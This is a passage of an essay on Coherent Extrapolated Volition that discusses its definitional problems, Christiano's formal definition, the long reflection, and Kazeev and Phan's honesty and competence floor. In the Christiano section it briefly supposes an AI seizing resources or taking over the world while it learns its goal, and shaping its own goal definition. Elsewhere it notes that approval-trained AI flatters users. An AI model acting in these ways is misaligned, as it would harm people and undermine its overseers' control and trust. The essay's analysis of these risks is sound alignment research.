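Critics who call CEV poorly defined may mean that nobody can write the procedure down, that its key words already assume some view of what is good, or that even a complete procedure would not give a single answer. A target can have any one of these faults without the others. For example, nobody could write out every prime number below 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but the definition of a prime settles which numbers belong on the list. We can't look for the wisest person in London until somebody decides what wisdom is. "The number whose square is four" is clear and easy to work out, but it fits both 2 and −2.

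The example of Nadia illustrated the lack of a single answer, since her wishes could depend on which of two arguments she heard first. The other two complaints are about the definition itself. Some researchers have tried to make it more precise, while others would choose a different target.

### Writing the procedure down

Yudkowsky never claimed he could write the procedure down. In 2004 he described programming it with ordinary skills as "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and he expected programmers to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

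He hoped to write down the question by defining the improvements to a person's mind well enough that estimating the resulting opinion would be a matter of simple fact. Nobody could make that estimate accurately, just as nobody can accurately predict next month's weather, but it would be clear what was being estimated.

Parts of the question were also missing. The machine is supposed to predict what people will come to value and protect it now, but its own actions will strongly shape what they come to value. Suppose people would love monuments in a distant galaxy if the machine built them, and would love the wilderness there if it didn't. Each plan would then produce people who approved of it. Yudkowsky was still working out how to order the steps so that the calculation did not loop forever, and he accepted that his remaining problems might be "impossible or ill-defined".

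A list of values would not be easier to complete. Arbital mentions one by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, consciousness, health and more than 25 other things that are good in themselves. The list is certainly incomplete, and according to Arbital, only an analysis of human minds could complete it.

### Using wisdom to define wisdom

CEV depends on what people would want if they were better judges, so somebody has to decide what makes a judge better. A reader suggested to Yudkowsky that a few exceptionally wise people might have a better goal than everyone else. Yudkowsky asked how the machine would recognise wisdom without relying on somebody's judgement. If the programmers wrote their own criteria and had the machine find people who met them, he thought they would be "taking over the world by proxy". And if even the wisest people were not good enough, the machine would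 have to extrapolate them too, and then it might as well extrapolate everybody.

He agrees that we cannot define wisdom by asking what wiser people would mean by it, and invents the word "flongy" to show why. If you don't know what "flongy" means, it is useless to ask what definition you would choose if you were flongier, because you can't take the first step. But you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, since that question doesn't mention wisdom. You can then use the answer in another round:

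*W₁* = the definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster

*Wₙ₊₁* = the definition you would choose if you were wise in the sense of *Wₙ*

The process ends when a round returns the definition that went into it.

This is a good reply to the charge of circularity. Engineers did something similar when they used lathes with imperfect screws to cut better screws, and then used those to build better lathes. But they could measure each new screw, and nobody has a comparable way to measure a definition of wisdom.

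How much the starting point matters depends on how people would respond to becoming wiser. Suppose we score definitions of wisdom from 0, where wisdom is all boldness, to 100, where it is all caution. Each round might halve a definition's distance from 50, because people learn the value of whichever trait they lack. Or it might double the distance, up to the ends of the scale, because people come to admire their dominant trait even more.

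| Round | Distance halves, from 40 | Distance halves, from 60 | Distance doubles, from 40 | Distance doubles, from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 48.75 | 51.25 | 0 | 100 |

Two teams of programmers who start with a modest disagreement will end up with almost the same definition if the distance halves. If it doubles, they will end up disagreeing completely, even though neither team has made a mistake in the procedure.

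Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choice of starting definition may have a huge effect. He suggests that the machine could survey the possible definitions and work out whether extrapolated philosophers would think one of them clearly best. He also points out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might change the fate of humanity. This shows that the programmers can't avoid having some influence. But the bird's influence is unintended, whereas programmers who could foresee where each definition led might choose the one that suited them.

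The starting words are also less clear than they seem. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this wish comes from the goodness of their heart. If they saw a printout of their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Someone else might read the same printout and decide the bitterness was justified.

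Self-control is even harder to make precise. Suppose Nadia works every weekend and keeps promising herself that she will stop. With perfect self-control she might rest, or she might work without ever being tempted to rest. To say which of these counts as self-control, we have to know which part of her should be in charge, which Arbital describes as an open question.

One could try to avoid the problem by extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. Yudkowsky replies that whoever proposes this has already judged compassion to be better than hatred, and that CEV should extrapolate the ability to make that judgement. Extrapolating the ability keeps one team's moral opinions from becoming permanent rules, but the team still has to decide how to do it.

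### Christiano's mathematical definition

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. He wanted the goal to be "not terrible", meaning that a machine pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously cause terrible consequences. He knew of no earlier precise goal that met this standard, but he did not think his own adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

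His definition has four steps.

1. Scan one person's brain, and define the person mathematically as a model that explains the scan.
2. Describe an imaginary environment in which this person has unlimited computing power and can spend centuries working out what is good.
3. Let *U* be the result that the person eventually gives.
4. Build a real AI that tries to make *U* as high as possible.

The result could be a utility function or just a number. A number would be enough, because the imaginary person could use the unlimited computing power to study the real AI and give a high number only if the AI behaved well.

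Nobody has to carry out the first three steps in full. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate exactly. We can estimate it, since roughly one in 9 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime, but nobody knows whether the total is odd or even. Similarly, the AI might be confident that the person would object to torturing everybody, but have no idea whether they would prefer cities or wilderness in a distant galaxy.

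This definition goes further than the 2004 paper in specifying the procedure. It also avoids the word "wiser", because the imaginary person decides how to reflect. But the designers have to choose the person and the environment, and these choices determine much of what the word used to determine.

A commenter in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, points out that it would fail if the person were a village fool, and asks how we can know that a reasonably intelligent person is intelligent enough. Another compares the person to a kidnap victim who must spend a lifetime in a box deciding whether to cure someone of cancer. After ten years the victim might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite.

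The reply is that someone with unlimited computing power could create a pleasant place to live and a community to work with. But the person might create an attractive companion and then put off the question for ever. They would also have to create and organise the other members of the community while keeping everyone's values from drifting, which one commenter thinks is far too much for one person. And they would soon realise that they were living in a hypothetical situation, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

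Even if the imaginary person would answer well, the real AI has to learn something about the answer. Suppose the designers replace the brain scan with a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the scan but nobody can feasibly turn back into the scan. If no other scan shares the code, the definition still identifies the same person and the same *U*. But an AI that had only the definition could not tell that *U* forbids torture. The commenter who proposed this example shows that a goal can be perfectly precise and still give a machine almost no guidance. The designers might let the AI watch or question people, but they would then depend on it to draw the right conclusions.

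An AI that did not yet know what *U* favoured might also do a lot of damage while finding out. More computing power would probably help it work out *U*, whatever *U* turns out to be, so the AI might consume everything within reach to get that power. One commenter thinks that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to do so without destroying it, and worries more that the AI would never manage to do anything. The first point is reassuring only if the AI learns early that people would want to survive.

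The AI might also influence the definition of its own goal. If the imaginary person predicts the AI's behaviour before answering, the AI might choose its behaviour so that the person sets an easy goal. The commenters discuss preventing this by giving the person no information from the AI. But the person might eventually need to study the AI to steer it properly, so somebody would have to decide when that was safe.

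Besides values, designers could leave an AI to work out the theory of how to make decisions. Christiano considers this in *Indirect decision theory* and is not convinced that it is impossible. But the AI would need some way of making decisions in the meantime, just as CEV needs an initial definition of improvement.

Another approach would start from models of people's brains, identify the decision procedure in each, and work out what each person would value if they were rational. This requires a theory of what it means for a physical brain to have a value. A commenter in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* prefers Christiano's method because it assumes less about metaethics. This seems right to me, although the method assumes less partly because it leaves the imaginary person to answer questions we would otherwise need a theory of value to answer.

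### Whether the calculation would contain people

If the AI ran Christiano's definition instead of reasoning about it, somebody might really spend centuries in that environment. CEV carries the same risk on a much larger scale. Suppose a machine tried ten methods of extrapolation on eight billion people and simulated each person for a thousand years. If the simulated people were conscious, they would live through 80 trillion years in total, 125 times as many as everyone now alive would live if they all reached 80. Many of the simulated lives might be miserable, and the machine would end all of them when the extrapolation finished.

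Yudkowsky doubts that the machine would need such detail. We predict our friends' reactions all the time without making copies of them in our heads. A population can also be easier to predict than a person. If each of eight billion people had an independent 50% chance of supporting some plan, we couldn't predict any one person's answer, but the share in favour would almost certainly be within 0.002 percentage points of 50%.

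This works only for errors that cancel out. If a simplified model overestimated everyone's chance of supporting the plan by 5%, it would be just as wrong about humanity as about Nadia. A machine that avoided creating conscious people might well make such errors, because its models would have to leave out whatever makes people conscious, and that could be what changes their minds about grief or cruelty.

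Yudkowsky also noticed that the rule might prevent the machine from extrapolating people's views on what counts as a conscious simulation. The machine needs that answer to determine which simulations are safe to run, but it might have to run some of them to get it. He had no solution in 2004. The designers could choose a cautious definition of consciousness themselves, with some loss of accuracy.

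### Whether Yudkowsky has disowned CEV

People still disagree about how seriously Yudkowsky takes CEV. An April 2026 edit to LessWrong's entry on CEV removed the misleading claim that he soon considered it obsolete.

Since 2004, however, he has become much more pessimistic about anyone carrying it out. In the 2023 note on Arbital about bargaining with cruel people, he added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing" (meaning people with ordinary human intelligence), even if they had a long time to deliberate. This goes further than the main text of the entry, which only advises leaving CEV to a second AI. If he is right, people might have to become more intelligent before a second project attempted CEV.

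Yudkowsky has not disowned CEV as a description of what an ideal machine would do, but he advises against anyone today trying to build one.

It is less clear whether CEV is a specification we could check a given machine against, or only a pointer to the kind of thing we should look for. Arbital often uses it as a pointer. Advocates claim that if we ask how to help people without being a jerk, and then try to make our method more exact, we will arrive at CEV.

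Some defenders value CEV as a fair starting point that people could agree on before anyone knows how to build the machine. A critic of the term prefers "human values", which makes it more obvious how much work remains. People also often use "CEV" to mean whatever one person would want after reflection, and LessWrong's entry lists a 2026 post entitled "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad". This use leaves out the agreement between people that makes CEV cautious.

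Yudkowsky has explained that "coherent" means the machine should act only on those of people's extrapolated wishes that cohere, not that the wishes are bound to do so. A machine that enforced the wishes of the wisest tenth of humanity would plainly break this rule. CEV is therefore more definite than "do what is good for people", although nobody could check a finished machine against it in detail.

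### Reflecting before deciding

People could also do the reflecting themselves, over centuries or much longer, before making any choice they can't reverse. Some philosophers call this a long reflection. The machine Byrnes imagined, for example, would set up such a period and follow the result.

There is plenty of time for reflection. On Ord's figures, humanity would lose about one part in 500,000 of what it can reach by reflecting for ten thousand years, and one part in 5,000 by reflecting for a million. Even a million years would be worthwhile if the extra thought improved what people did with the rest by a tenth of a percent.

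This plan avoids several of CEV's problems. Nobody has to separate Nadia's values from her mistakes, or simulate her and risk creating a conscious copy. She would also understand the reasoning behind her conclusions because she would have done it herself, whereas under CEV the machine might act on a conclusion that she would need years of education to follow.

Yudkowsky wanted some of the same things. He thought CEV would hurt people if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. If they got into the habit of consulting their extrapolated selves, they might one day have no other way to answer questions. He hoped CEV would give humanity time to grow up, so it could be one way of arranging a long reflection. The rules for that reflection would then come from people's extrapolated wishes, whereas designers who skipped the extrapolation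 would have to base the rules on their present opinions.

Those rules would have to settle who takes part, whether parents may raise children never to question a religion, and how persuasive a machine may be. The same commenter who compared the talk's design with Christiano's also suggests that many people may want to freeze their moral views because they are competing for status. If the rules allow this, such people may drop out of the reflection at the start, but if the rules forbid it, whoever wrote them has already decided that open-mindedness matters more than loyalty.

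Real reflection also happens only once. A machine could try Nadia's two arguments in both orders and discover that they lead to opposite conclusions. Nadia herself would consider them in only one order, and might never suspect that the other would have led her to the opposite conclusion. Similarly, a long reflection would give humanity a definite answer, but would not show that it was the only answer humanity could have reached.

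It would also be hard to say which choices count as irreversible. People would go on dying and having children during the reflection, and galaxies would go on moving out of reach. An authority would have to stop impatient settlers from taking the nearest galaxies for themselves. It would need to last longer than any government has, without using its power to decide the outcome of the reflection. If people can create such an authority, I think a long reflection is a better plan than asking a machine to guess the answer, but creating one may be as hard as many of the problems the reflection is meant to postpone.

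### Requirements that do not depend on what people want

Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a different kind of target in *Position*, a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws". They focus mainly on the AI systems people use now, and argue that developers should not align these with whatever people prefer, even if the systems represent every culture fairly. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. An AI that faithfully represented such views would sometimes have to recommend hitting children.

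People's immediate reactions can also conflict with what they say they want. Most users say they value accuracy and honesty, but they reward an AI for agreeing with them, so training on their approval teaches it to flatter them. Kazeev and Phan would therefore require all AI systems to meet four requirements, which they call a floor, and allow cultural differences only within those limits.

| Requirement | What it answers to | A possible test |
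|---|---|---|
| Competence | Results | Whether a business plan produces a working business |
| Accuracy | Reality | How well the system's forecasts turn out |
| Honesty | The system's own estimates | Whether its stated confidence survives a change of wording |
| Lawfulness | Predictable, impersonal rules | Independent measures of how predictably institutions apply rules |

Competence is the objective, and the other three are limits on how the system may pursue it. In an invented example, 60% of patients finish a treatment when an AI describes it honestly, and 75% do when it exaggerates the benefits. A system optimising only for results would exaggerate. Under this proposal, it may choose its words and timing carefully, as a good doctor would, but it may not lie. If no useful answer meets all three limits, it can refuse.

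Kazeev and Phan accept that the limits can't be absolute in practice. An AI that lectured every user who asked for a sales pitch would soon lose its users, so it may write the pitch but not invent a testimonial. Some laws require it to leave information out, in which case it should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires it to make a false statement, any answer would violate the floor, and the developer must either obey the law or leave that market.

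They share CEV's aim of going beyond people's present preferences, but they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because what people would want remains the final test. Their own requirements are meant to be useful for almost any goal. Accuracy and competence are already part of CEV, since a machine must know things and reason well to work out what people would want if they knew more. Developers can test both today, but not CEV's final answer.

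The two proposals could conflict over honesty. If extrapolated humanity would approve of comforting lies, a machine running CEV would tell them, but Kazeev and Phan's system would not. Their honesty rule protects people from a bad extrapolation, but it also prevents a good one from correcting the rule. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into CEV for this reason. I would still keep the rule, because people who can't trust what a machine tells them have little chance of noticing its other mistakes.

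A critic might say that the four requirements are themselves Western values. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but answer that each requirement can be tested against something other than people's preferences. This answer works well for accuracy but less well for competence, because somebody has to choose which results count. A school could aim at high earnings, independence or good citizenship, and Kazeev and Phan leave that choice to the user or to local values.

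The four requirements also seem too weak to exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want to exclude. Hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An AI there could truthfully tell a parent how to make a child obey by hitting them, and accurately describe the likely harm, without breaking any of the three limits. To refuse, it would have to treat the harm to the child as a reason that outweighs the parent's goal. Kazeev and Phan allow for further safety rules against lawful but harmful answers, but those rules require a view of what counts as harm.

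Kazeev and Phan also bring back extrapolation in another way. They want researchers to train systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences, which is very close to CEV's "if we knew more". They also appeal to the values people aspire to, much as Yudkowsky appeals to the people we wish we were. A machine trained this way would be a more trustworthy adviser about settling a lifeless galaxy of ten billion stars. It could give us honest estimates of how many people might live there and what would be lost if they did, but we would still have to decide whether to settle it.
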